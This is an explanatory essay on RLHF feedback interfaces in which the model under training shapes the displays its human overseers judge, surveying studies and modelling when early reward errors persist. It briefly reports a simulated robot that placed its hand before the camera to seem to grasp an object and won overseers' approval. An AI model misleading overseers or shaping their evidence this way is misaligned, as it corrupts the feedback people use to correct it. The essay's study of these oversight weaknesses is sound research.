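# When a model in training arranges the evidence its human overseers see

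## How a learner comes to shape what its overseers see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People compare samples of what the system does, and training makes it produce more of what they prefer. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. Researchers scaled it up on simulated robots and video games in 2017, and developers now use it to train large language models.

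In some training methods, the system being trained helps shape what its human judges see on screen. Its current estimate of what people want determines which samples are shown side by side, how they are grouped, or what score appears next to them. People's judgments then update the estimate, which in turn affects the next screen. If the estimate was wrong at the start, the screen might make the mistake harder to notice, and so harder to remove.

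It is unclear how much this matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the design of these screens "more of an art than a science", because researchers have not thoroughly studied how small changes affect users.

### The training cycle

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training cycle that later work builds on. The learner, meaning the whole system under training, consists mainly of two networks. The policy acts, and the reward model estimates what people want. The policy tries out behaviour in a simulated task, and software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the result. An overseer, the person whose judgments train the learner, watches both clips and says which is better. The reward model trains on these answers, called comparisons, until its scores predict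 people's choices. The policy then trains to earn high scores from the reward model, its behaviour changes, and the overseers receive new clips.

Collecting human comparisons throughout training helps catch mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless volleys. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a similar process for language models, in which each round the latest policy writes pairs of answers, new preferences are collected, and both the reward model and the policy are trained again. A display that biases people's judgments towards the learner's existing estimate would therefore make new comparisons less able to correct that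 estimate.

To follow an error round the cycle, suppose a simulated robot arm with two segments must bring its fingertip to a dot in the lower left of the picture. (*Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (Zhang, Carroll and colleagues, 2022) uses a task of this kind.) In the first few comparisons, the better pose usually happens to have its upper arm pointing at the dot, so the reward model learns to score the direction of the upper arm instead of the position of the fingertip. It now gives high scores to folded poses, in which the upper arm points at the dot but the forearm doubles back and leaves the fingertip far away. Anyone who looked properly at a folded pose would see that it fails.

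The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into ratings. If the reward model gives items A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The reward model's prediction depends only on the gap between two scores. If the faulty reward model gives a folded pose 2.0 and a pose that really reaches the dot 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the model predicts that people will prefer the folded pose about 82% of the time. Training then adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. If overseers keep choosing the pose that reaches the dot, the gap shrinks and then reverses. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the predicted share of choices comes to match the real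 share. When nine overseers in ten choose the good pose, training corrects the error by putting that pose about 2.2 points ahead.

### Three ways to affect the screen

The learner can influence which items overseers see. Some of this is unavoidable, since the policy produces the behaviour being judged. Active learning also lets the learner choose the items people judge next, usually those where its predictions are least certain. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent overseers the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. In the arm example, if all three reward models make the same mistake about folded poses, their predictions don't differ and folded poses seldom reach an overseer, so the error lasts even though nobody has misjudged anything.

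The learner can also affect how items are arranged, meaning their layout, order or grouping, whatever the items are. It can do this through an embedding, a list of numbers by which a model represents an item. Items the model treats as similar get similar numbers, so they lie close together when software plots them as points on a map. Zhang and colleagues' interface makes such a map partly from the reward model's own embedding, to group states that probably deserve similar scores. On a map like that, folded poses may appear among the poses that reach the dot because the reward model scores both highly.

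The learner can also put an answer on the screen. When the labeller may accept or change that answer, the practice is called label suggestion. Even a number alone may affect the labeller's judgment. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of routes in a small delivery game. One group saw how many points each route had earned, another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw no numbers. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but both groups that saw them made choices that followed their own statistic more closely than the control group's choices did. The numbers came from the true reward, the game's known correct score, so the experiment shows that a figure beside an item can change judgments, but it does not show what a mistaken figure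 would do. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, uses a similar screen that displays each clip's total reward above it to help volunteers with close calls. The influence of a value seen beforehand is called anchoring, and psychologists have studied it for decades.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly separate the rule that selects items from the effects of the interface, the current policy and earlier items on people's answers. The two can overlap, because an item shown first can influence how people judge later ones. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it crashing, before all of them compared the same kinds of driving clips. Those who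 saw the crash leaned more towards cautious driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no video.

### Confirmation loops and lock-in

A confirmation loop is a cycle in which the learner's belief shapes the display, the display shifts human judgments towards that belief, and those judgments retrain the learner. ("Belief" here means no more than the current estimate in the reward model.) An experimenter can check each link separately:

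- **Belief to screen.** Change the reward model's scores, keep the items the same, and see whether the display changes.
- **Screen to judgment.** Show the same items in the learner's display and in a neutral one, and see whether judgments under the learner's display sit closer to its scores.
- **Judgment to belief.** Train one copy of the reward model on each set of judgments, and see whether the first copy keeps more of the original estimate.

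A neutral display is one that carries no trace of the learner's estimate: random positions, random order, no suggested answers.

A loop does not always make an error last. In the folded-pose example, if the learner's display raises the share of overseers who prefer the folded pose from 10% to 30%, the reward model still ends up ranking the good pose higher, by 0.8 points instead of 2.2, and the error goes away. If the display raises the share to 60%, the folded pose stays 0.4 points ahead however many comparisons overseers make.

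Lock-in occurs when an early error survives rounds of feedback that would have removed it under a neutral display. To test for it, an experimenter starts two runs with the same error, training procedure and amount of feedback, but uses a neutral display in one and the display being tested in the other. The experimenter must also decide in advance how many rounds to allow and how small the error must become to count as removed. If only the neutral run removes the error, the other run shows lock-in over that number of rounds. If both remove it but the other run takes longer, the display caused a delay. If neither removes it, the error's survival can't be attributed to the display.

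Errors can persist for many other reasons. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of the cycle with a large reward model in place of the human judges, so no person saw a screen. The trained reward models moved closer to the large model's preferences with successive rounds. Yet some policies carried over between rounds never recovered from exploiting the first reward model's mistakes, while policies restarted each round avoided the problem. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that fit their earliest experience so closely that they learn badly afterwards, even from data that would be good enough for another agent. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have since moved towards more mechanical explanations, such as units in the network that stop responding. A neutral display would have made no difference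 in any of these cases. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which is about chatbots and their users, uses "lock-in" for any set of beliefs that becomes dominant and persistent. That definition describes an outcome, so it would include cases in which the display played no part.

### Neither noise nor deceit

Training methods allow for mistakes by the people who label data. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are coin flips. If nine overseers in ten would otherwise choose the good pose, the coin flips reduce its share from 90% to 86%. Random answers pull the share towards half but cannot push it below half, so more comparisons still lead to the right ranking. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that most methods treat people as noisy but unbiased, when their feedback depends on context and changes during the interaction. A confirmation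 loop is an awkward kind of bias because its direction depends on the learner's current estimate. Collecting more comparisons through the same screen adds more answers with this bias.

The loop also doesn't require a model that sets out to fool anyone. Learners sometimes end up misleading their overseers through their behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. Overseers approved, and the behaviour earned reward. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The folded poses involve no such misleading behaviour. The policy does what the reward model scores highly, the plotting software puts similar numbers near each other, and the overseer answers honestly.

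### Why anyone would build such a display

Human time is the scarce resource. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds per comparison and made up to 5,500 comparisons for a single game, but they still judged less than 1% of what the policy did. Judging similar items together is much quicker. Suppose an overseer circles 50 poses near the dot and 50 that get only halfway, then ranks the first group higher. This gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 comparisons, which would take nearly three hours to make one at a time. Many of them give the reward model nearly the same information, so the real gain is smaller than 2,500 separate comparisons would imply, but it could still be large.

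The worry follows from the same arithmetic. If the reward model's embedding places ten folded poses in the first group and the overseer misses them, the ranking will contain 500 false comparisons, each favouring a folded pose over one that gets closer to the dot. A careless click in an ordinary comparison produces only one false label, whereas these 500 come from a single oversight and all support the error that put the folded poses in the group.

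Grouping could also help overseers correct the error. If the folded poses form a tight clump, an overseer who inspects one of them can mark down the whole clump at once, and the error disappears faster than it would have in a random layout. Even if a grouped display distorts some judgments, it may still give better results for the same hours of work because it gathers so many more judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues remark that RLHF for language models relies on the strong assumption that the interface either does not matter or is good enough to draw out people's stable preferences. Someone has to check that assumption when the learner helps to shape the display.

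Different studies test different links in the loop that runs from the learner's beliefs to the screen, to the overseers' judgments, and back to its beliefs. Tests of interfaces built from a learner's representations show whether its beliefs affect what the screen shows, and whether training succeeds even so. Experiments that show labellers a model's answer, or that vary order and grouping, test how the screen affects judgment, but most don't retrain a model afterwards. Training experiments with distorted judgments test how judgments affect the learner's beliefs. Mathematical models show how strong the links must be for an early error to last. Studies of recommender systems and chatbots cover the whole loop, but in those settings the screen usually changes what people see as well as how they see it. Trials of remedies weaken one link and measure the difference. Testing for lock-in itself requires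 the paired runs, with real people at the screen in both.

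## Tests of interfaces built from the learner's own representations

CLRVis, a mapping interface designed by Zhang and colleagues, is the clearest published case of a learner helping to arrange the evidence its overseers see. They designed it to save overseers' time and tested it for that, but they didn't test whether early errors last. Their design contains every step of a possible confirmation loop, so their results at least show whether training can succeed with such a display.

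### How CLRVis turns a map into comparisons

In each round, the policy first acts in a simulated task while software saves states, which here are still moments rather than clips. The overseer sees 2,000 of these states as dots on a map. To place the dots, the software describes each state in two ways. The first is an image embedding, 512 numbers that a network produces from a picture of the state. The network trains on random crops, learning to give similar numbers to two crops of the same picture and different numbers to crops of different pictures, so the embedding reflects only what a state looks like. The second is the reward model's own embedding, which the software joins to the image embedding once the reward model has learned from a first round of human feedback.

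The joined list is too long to draw, so the software compresses it twice. Principal component analysis first cuts it to 50 numbers, keeping the directions in which the states differ most. A method called t-SNE then finds each state's nearest neighbours among those shorter lists and moves the dots on the page until the same neighbours sit together. The map preserves which states are neighbours, but the gaps between distant groups mean little. The reward model can affect which states are neighbours.

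In the folded poses, the robot's upper arm points at the dot but its fingertip is far away. These poses look quite different from ones that reach the dot, so the image embedding tends to keep the two apart, while the faulty reward model's embedding may place them close together. Whether they stay apart after principal component analysis depends partly on which half of the joined list varies more from state to state, because the analysis favours the directions with the most variation.

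The overseer moves a cursor over the dots to see the pictures they represent, and uses a lasso tool to circle a cluster of states that seem to deserve similar rewards. After circling several clusters, the overseer types in their order from worst to best. The software then pairs each state with every state in the lower-ranked clusters and records a comparison for each pair. The reward model and the policy then train as usual, and the next round starts with new states, a new image embedding and a new map.

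### The cost of one badly drawn cluster

Suppose an overseer circles and ranks five clusters of 40 states each. The five clusters make ten pairs, and each pair gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 comparisons, so one ranking produces 16,000. If the top cluster includes eight folded poses that belong below everything in the other four, each of them wins 4 × 40 = 160 comparisons that it should lose. That makes 8 × 160 = 1,280 wrong comparisons, or 8% of the total.

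An error rate of 8% is more serious here than it sounds, because all the mistakes concern the same eight states. The training method of Christiano and colleagues already allows for one answer in ten being a coin flip, but coin flips are spread evenly over all states, so each state still collects mostly correct answers. Here, every comparison that includes a folded pose is wrong and the rest are right. Averaging over the batch can't help, because the batch contains no correct answers about folded poses.

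The correction has to come from later feedback. If the reward model scores all folded poses alike and gives every comparison equal weight, an overseer judging one pair at a time would need more than 1,280 correct answers to outnumber the wrong ones, which takes over an hour at three seconds each. But if the next map gathers 40 folded poses into their own cluster, ranking it last of five produces 6,400 correct comparisons at once. How quickly overseers can correct the error therefore depends heavily on whether the map groups the folded poses together or scatters them among the good ones, so it matters how the reward model's embedding changes the map.

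### What the CLRVis tests found

Zhang and colleagues set three tasks in a physics simulator. A two-part arm had to reach a fixed dot, a simplified cheetah had to stand on its head, and a jointed swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe. The researchers wrote a true reward for each task and hid it from the learner. They compared CLRVis with the older method, in which an overseer compares two states at a time. They gave the older method an advantage by simulating an overseer that never made a mistake and took only three seconds per answer.

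CLRVis was still faster. On the arm task, the older method of single comparisons took 3,345 seconds of human time to reach its best result, and CLRVis reached the same level in 1,330 seconds, about 2.5 times faster. On the cheetah task, the times were 12,489 and 1,800 seconds, a difference of about 7 times. The researchers had expected the older method to match or beat CLRVis given unlimited time, because it had fewer mislabelled comparisons, but it did slightly worse.

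This result counts against the strongest version of the worry, that a map shaped by the learner will make training fail. A reward model that has seen one round of feedback must contain errors, but in these tasks those errors didn't stop the policy from getting close to the best achievable score. How far the result generalizes depends on who was judging and what the map contained, and the evidence on both is thin.

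Most of the overseers were programs. The simulated overseer groups neighbouring dots automatically and drops groups that are too small or too varied. It then picks clusters spread evenly from low to high true reward and ranks them by their average true reward. If a bad map places folded poses among good ones, the program puts them in the same cluster and mislabels them. A human overseer who sees a folded pose surrounded by excellent ones might also judge it more kindly, but the program can't be influenced in this way because it reads the quality of each cluster from the true reward. If "too varied" refers to true reward, as the paper's wording suggests, the program also discards the most badly mixed clusters, which a person could do only by checking many dots.

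A real person replaced the program for three runs on each of the arm and swimmer tasks. The person did about as well as the program on the arm task and somewhat better on the swimmer task, where one simulated run went poorly. But the swimmer task needed only one round of feedback, and the map in the first round doesn't include the reward model's embedding. Nearly all the evidence about a real person using a map built partly from the learner's own embedding therefore comes from three runs on the arm task, where anyone can see at a glance whether the fingertip is on the dot.

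Zhang and colleagues don't report running CLRVis without the reward model's embedding, which would have been the obvious check. They show the arm-task map after zero, four and eight rounds, coloured by true reward. As training goes on, states with similar rewards gather together and the map becomes easier to use. The reward model's embedding probably contributed, but by then the policy was producing different states and the image embedding had also changed, so we can't separate the causes from these pictures.

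Some runs also got stuck, with the policy settling on behaviour that earned little reward. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the map showed too few kinds of state, which is a simpler explanation than lock-in. The map included only states that the latest policy had visited, and a policy that keeps doing the same thing visits few kinds. If an arm only ever folds, no map of its poses will contain one that reaches the dot, however neutrally the software arranges them. The researchers therefore let the current policy start each episode and switched to random actions after a randomly chosen time. This changes which states the overseer sees but not the method of arranging them, so it doesn't show whether the arrangement also contributed.

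### An interface that keeps the reward model out of the layout

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also has overseers judge whole groups, but builds the layout without the reward model. Its interface shows short videos of simulated robots. Software measures how similar two movements are from the positions and angles of the joints, and can line up a fast movement with a slow one. It merges the most similar movements into small groups, and those into larger groups, to form a tree that it draws as a ring. Clicking on a segment of the ring selects a whole branch. The overseer compares two branches side by side, and can first remove a video that doesn't belong or move it to the other group. An overseer could catch the eight folded poses this way before they turn into comparisons.

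The researchers chose the tree after comparing it with flat maps in ten cases. Groups from the tree varied less in true reward than clusters from a t-SNE map. But the researchers built their t-SNE maps from movement data alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding a reward model's embedding would have helped or hurt.

The learner still influences which comparisons the interface suggests. The software looks for disagreement among three reward models, as Christiano and colleagues' did, but applies the idea to groups. It ranks each pair of groups by

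$$s = \frac{v_{\text{between}}}{r \, v_{\text{within}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $v_{\text{between}}$ is the average disagreement over pairs that take one behaviour from each group, $v_{\text{within}}$ is the average over pairs inside a group, $r$ is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With disagreements of 0.6 between groups and 0.2 within them, two groups of equal size score 3. If one group has eight members and the other has two, the score drops to 0.75. The formula therefore favours groups of similar size, with high disagreement among the reward models over how to rank pairs between groups and low disagreement over pairs within them.

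If all three reward models share an error, it still isn't suggested to users, but users of this interface can open the branch of folded poses anyway. The shared error doesn't affect where that branch sits.

Kompatscher and colleagues also chose not to show the rewards that the models predict, so as "to not influence the users decision". They didn't test whether showing them would influence people, though the route-comparison experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggests that it could. The interface does show people their own earlier preferences, as coloured lines across the ring. These lines help people avoid repeating work, but may also encourage them to stick to an early misjudgment.

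Like Zhang and colleagues, this team found that policies could get stuck. When they turned each group judgment into every possible pair, as CLRVis does, the resulting policies often settled on poor solutions. Their layout did not use the reward model, so runs can get stuck even without a map shaped by the learner. They blamed overfitting, in which the reward model learned the details of a few judgments too closely, and switched to sampling pairs. They keep only as many pairs as the larger group has members, and every member of both groups appears at least once.

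With the five clusters of 40, this rule keeps 40 comparisons per pair of clusters, or 400 in all. Each of the eight folded poses now appears in four comparisons, so 32 are wrong, which is still 8%. But one act of circling now carries less weight against judgments of single pairs. An overseer judging single pairs could outvote 32 wrong comparisons in under two minutes, while outvoting 1,280 would take more than an hour. The balance against another group ranking doesn't change, because sampling shrinks the correction as much as the error. Ranking a clump of 40 folded poses last now gives 160 correct comparisons instead of 6,400, which is still five times the number of wrong ones.

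Language-model developers have faced the same problem on a smaller scale. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked up to nine answers to a prompt, which yields up to 36 comparisons. The developers fed all the comparisons from one prompt into training as a single unit, because treating such closely related comparisons as separate evidence led to overfitting.

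### Does judging groups help by itself?

To find out where the benefit came from, Kompatscher and colleagues simulated three kinds of overseer on six tasks, with five runs of each. The first judged single pairs and the second judged groups, both selected by disagreement among the reward models. The third also judged groups but picked them by exploring. Scores in the last column are scaled so that the middle half of results runs from 0 to 1.

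| Simulated overseer | Comparisons produced, no limit | Final reward against single pairs, no limit | Score with equal numbers of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs, suggested | 400 | – | 0.582 |
| Groups, suggested | 1,209 | 41% higher, could be chance | −0.003 |
| Groups, explored | 690 | 69% higher | 0.920 |

Exploring groups clearly beat judging single pairs when the number of comparisons was unlimited, but suggested groups did worse than single pairs when every overseer supplied the same number. A comparison taken from a group judgment is less useful than one made separately, presumably because it overlaps with others from the same judgment. Groups help mainly by producing many more comparisons in the same time, so one mistake in a group judgment also produces many wrong comparisons.

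The explorer's score of 0.920 is limited evidence that people will find and fix a learner's errors on their own, because the simulated explorer chose its groups by looking up their true average returns and picking a spread from worst to best. Kompatscher and colleagues justify this by saying that a human explorer can perceive such things. Real people can perceive some of them, but only after opening the right branch and watching the videos. The simulation skips this search, which is where a misleading display would do harm. Even with access to the true returns, the explorer's lead over single pairs in the equal-numbers test was small enough to be chance.

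The team then tested the group interface on ten people, each with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Everyone used both this interface and ordinary pairwise comparison, in varying order, to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right. They gave feedback for seven three-minute rounds with each tool, and the models retrained after every round. The team told them to follow the software's suggestions two-thirds of the time when using the group interface.

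People produced 86.7% more comparisons with the group interface than with single pairs, and 10.8% of them were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single pairs. The robots trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for single pairs, and the group interface produced the better robot in seven of ten sessions. Participants found it more efficient but harder to use. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news item on the study from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), leads with a 60% improvement, which matches the difference between the two average rewards. It also mentions the limited number of participants, and Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference in robot quality is statistically significant.

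This study is most useful for the question of lock-in because of its design, in which real people judged, a model was retrained on their answers, and the cycle ran seven times with the true reward available to measure errors. It lacks a known error at the start and a second layout built from the reward model. Kompatscher and colleagues write that no real users had evaluated CLRVis, which overlooks its few runs with a real person, but they are right that nobody had run a proper user study of it.

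### Changing the order as people label

An interface can also adapt by reordering comparisons while people work. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) built such a system for videos of a robot arm moving cans from one table to another. They first interviewed twelve people and found that many were still working out what they cared about as they labelled. One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he assumed the robot couldn't then pick it up. He changed his mind after seeing the robot pick one up.

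FARPLS starts with videos that differ widely, so that people see the range of behaviour before settling on their standards. It groups the videos by hand-defined features such as collisions, speed and smoothness. Once a labeller has seen every group, the system favours pairs that few people have judged. It also takes into account how familiar the labeller is with that kind of pair, how similar the two videos are, and how much earlier labellers disagreed. The order depends on people's answers but not on a reward model. Lyu and colleagues suggest that future versions could also account for how informative a pair would be to the model, so that the learner's estimate would affect the order too.

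A study compared FARPLS with a plain interface, with 21 people using each. Every participant judged 105 different pairs, then saw ten of them again. People using FARPLS repeated their earlier answer 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those using the plain interface. The FARPLS group also took longer, averaging 1,877 seconds instead of 1,350.

However, higher consistency doesn't show that people judged more accurately, because a display that always nudged them towards the same wrong answer would raise it too. FARPLS even rewards repetition, because people who repeat their earlier answer see a message praising their care, while those who change it see a suggestion that they may need a break, even if they have learned to judge better since the first showing. The study can't isolate the effect of order, because FARPLS also added key moments from each video, charts of unusual features and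 progress messages. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the answers, so the results cover only the screen's effect on judgment.

None of these three projects plants an early error in the reward model and then compares a layout made by the learner with an independent one, and no published study is known to do so. CLRVis could be adapted for this test with few changes. Its first map already uses only the image embedding, so an experimenter could use that embedding alone in every round for half the runs and add the reward model's embedding in the other half.

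### Labelling pipelines in 2025 and 2026

Maps drawn from a reward model remain rare. Of the six feedback interfaces Shi compares, including CLRVis and the groupwise one, only CLRVis uses the reward model's embedding in its layout. Another, DxHF, uses a separate language model to split answers into individual claims and fade those less relevant to the question. Such a model changes what stands out on the screen, but its mistakes may not match the learner's unless developers use the learner itself to split and fade the claims.

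Developers much more commonly show people the learner's output as a starting point. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe training a model to answer search queries on RedNote, a large Chinese social platform. Expert annotators see the query, the candidate answers, some reference notes and the model's own analysis of what the user wanted. The annotators' scores calibrate a set of language-model judges, and the judges' scores train the model, which then writes further analyses.

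The analysis should help annotators judge unfamiliar topics, but it can also pass on a misreading. One example query in the paper is about which gate to use for Baixi, a scenic area on Changbai Mountain, and an earlier model confused Baixi with the West Slope. If the policy's analysis had contained that mistake, an annotator who didn't know the mountain might have marked down the correct answer, unless the reference notes revealed the mistake.

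Wu and colleagues say they split their annotators into two groups because of the risk of anchoring. One group scores from the query and answer alone, while the other also sees the automatic judges' reasoning and citations. Senior experts settle the cases where the groups disagree. This design is close to the test of the screen-to-judgment link described earlier, and it is part of a working product. The published results show how well the calibrated judges match human experts, but not how far the two groups differed, which would be more useful here.

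*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for researchers who sort large amounts of text into categories. A language model drafts the labels, an expert reviews them and describes in plain words what is wrong, and the system proposes a revised prompt for the expert to approve. The model itself does not change. The prompt contains the current estimate of what the expert wants, and anyone can read it, so an early error should be easier to spot there than in a reward model's numbers.

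Yuan and colleagues tested whether the tool could learn from labels that two trained coders had already made independently, so the coders didn't see the tool's drafts. Average accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points for one coder and 7.4 for the other. The two coders agreed on only 34.8% of messages when judging how intimate a disclosure was, and the tool learned each coder's interpretation. A prompt tuned on the first coder's labels matched that coder 75.2% of the time and the second coder 41.0%. This is evidence for the link from judgment to belief, because the system readily picks up one person's interpretation. If model drafts had first shifted that interpretation, the prompt would presumably have picked up the shift too. Experiments on label suggestion can test whether drafts do shift people's labels.

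The largest loops of this kind come from image labelling. Meta's Segment Anything models outline objects in pictures and train on outlines, called masks, that people help to produce. For *Segment Anything* (2023), annotators worked with the model's help while the developers kept retraining it on the new masks, and the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. In a second stage, annotators received images with some masks already filled in and added the missing ones. The model then produced the final 1.1 billion masks by itself.

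In *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a model proposed masks for a phrase such as "striped cat", and people accepted or rejected them and checked whether any cats were missing. They corrected by hand only the images that failed this second check. The developers also used the first round of accept-or-reject decisions, covering 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases, to train AI verifiers that took over much of the checking. They then retrained SAM 3 six times in one phase and seven in the next. If people had been too lenient towards some typical flaw in the early masks, the verifiers could have learned that leniency and applied it to millions of later ones. The check for missing objects works against this because it makes people look beyond what the model found. It also helps that the developers sought out images on which the current model failed, and that people can compare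 a mask's edge with the picture, which they can't do when judging which answer is more helpful.

Developers accept the risk because the method saves time. *SurgSLOT* (2025), which applies it to videos of surgery, measured how fast one annotator labeled 200 instruments with and without the method. The rate rose from 3 masks a minute to 26 with it. In that project, annotators correct each draft mask and a senior surgeon approves it.

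*SAM 2* (2024) reports something closer to a test for drift. Its developers cut labelling time from 37.8 seconds per frame to 4.5 by having annotators use the model. They then checked how often the resulting masks overlapped closely with masks from the first phase, when annotators had worked frame by frame without SAM 2, and found comparable quality. The first-phase masks weren't entirely independent, since those annotators had used the original Segment Anything model. The check also counts a mask as matching once the overlap passes 75%, so it could miss a habit of trimming thin handles or cables. The developers labelled their validation and test sets without SAM 2 to keep its biases out of the evaluation. Independent test data can expose such a habit, but the training data still come from people who saw the model's masks first.

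## Mathematical models of when early errors last

Until someone runs the paired test for lock-in, simple models can show how strongly a display must sway people for an early error to last, and what would make that error permanent rather than slow to fade.

### Labels pulled towards a running average

In an invented example, a learner estimates the score of one item by averaging every label it has received. The true score is 0, but the first labeller answers 1, so the estimate starts with an error of 1. Later labellers would all answer 0 on a neutral display, but their display shows the learner's current estimate, and each of them moves their answer a fraction $a$ of the way from 0 towards it. At $a = 0$ they ignore the estimate, and at $a = 1$ they copy it.

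If the error is $e_n$ after $n$ labels, the next label is off by $a e_n$, and the new average is off by

$$e_{n+1} = \frac{n e_n + a e_n}{n+1} = e_n\left(1 - \frac{1-a}{n+1}\right)$$

Each label removes a fraction $(1-a)/(n+1)$ of the remaining error. Multiplying these steps together gives

$$e_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{k+a}{k+1} \approx \frac{n^{-(1-a)}}{\Gamma(1+a)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a smooth version of the factorial. $\Gamma(1+a)$ stays between 0.88 and 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the power of $n$.

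| Pull towards the estimate, $a$ | Error after 100 labels | Labels needed to halve the error | Labels needed to cut it to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 5 | about 130 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | about 1,500 | about 15 billion |

At any $a$ below 1, partial anchoring slows correction but doesn't prevent it. The error eventually goes to zero because the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. At $a = 0.9$, though, no real project would last long enough to tell slow correction from none. An experimenter who allowed 100 labels and wanted an error of 0.1 or less would count even $a = 0.5$ as lock-in, since the anchored run just misses that target after 100 labels, while the neutral run reaches it in 10.

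Most of this delay occurs because the learner keeps training on old labels. If each round used only new labels, the error would be multiplied by $a$ every round, and even at $a = 0.9$ it would fall below 1% of its initial value in 44 rounds.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a general version of this second case, in which a model's predictions change the data that later train it. The average label for item $x$ is $\alpha f^*(x) + \beta h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the model's current prediction and $f^*(x)$ is the stable signal, the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the model. If the feedback strength $\beta$ is between −1 and 1, the effect of the starting predictions fades with repeated retraining. If $\beta$ is above 1, predictions grow without bound, but Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions brings them back to a multiple of the stable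 signal. That is enough for a ranking, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged.

Even if a learner's initial estimates stop mattering, its final ranking can be wrong when feedback is stronger for some items than others. With retraining on new data and no penalty, each item's estimate settles at its stable signal divided by $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is the feedback strength. Suppose a good answer has a signal of 1.0 and a feedback strength of 0.5, while a worse one has 0.8 and 0.7. The good answer settles at 2.0 and the worse one at about 2.7. This error would appear whatever the initial estimates were, so it comes from the display and not from an early mistake. Pure anchoring avoids it because labellers who give more weight to the estimate give equally less to the true score, so every item settles at its true score.

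### Majority votes under a misleading display

Many judgments are choices between two options, and a common safeguard is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If five labellers each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right 84% of the time:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}, \qquad p = 0.7$$

Suppose the display favours the wrong answer, and each labeller adopts that answer with probability $c$ and otherwise judges as usual. Each labeller's accuracy falls to $0.7(1-c)$. At $c = 0.36$ it is about 45%, and a majority vote becomes less reliable than a single labeller.

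| Chance that each labeller is right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right | Average rounds until 5 labellers get it right | Average rounds until 25 labellers get it right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 45% | 41% | 31% | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 6% | 0.04% | 17 | about 2,700 |

Adding labellers cancels out their independent errors but reinforces any error that most of them share. It starts to make the majority less accurate when each labeller's accuracy falls below one half. A labeller who is right with probability $p$ on a neutral display reaches that point when they copy a wrong answer with probability $c = 1 - 1/(2p)$. This threshold is 29% for a labeller who is 70% accurate on a neutral display and 44% for one who is 90% accurate.

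The last two columns assume that the item comes back every round and that one correct majority is enough to replace the learner's answer. Under those assumptions the error always goes away in the end, even if that takes thousands of rounds.

Copying also protects correct answers. When the display is right, the same 36% copying rate raises individual accuracy to 81% and the five-person majority's accuracy to 95%. If each majority sets the next display, an item is wrong in about 11% of rounds in the long run, compared with 16% on a neutral display. With 71% copying, which produces the 20% row, the long-run figure falls to about 9%. But at that rate, 56% of the items that begin wrong are wrong ten rounds later, compared with 16% on a neutral display. Researchers who measured only overall accuracy could therefore report an improvement while early errors were lasting much longer.

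### Items that nobody judges again

An error can last forever only if the chance of correcting it falls toward zero fast enough. If that chance is $u_k$ in round $k$, the probability that the error is never corrected is the product of all the terms $1 - u_k$. With any constant chance, however small, the product is zero. It is also zero if the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, since the product after $n$ rounds is $1/(n+1)$. But if the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product approaches 1/2, so half of such errors last forever.

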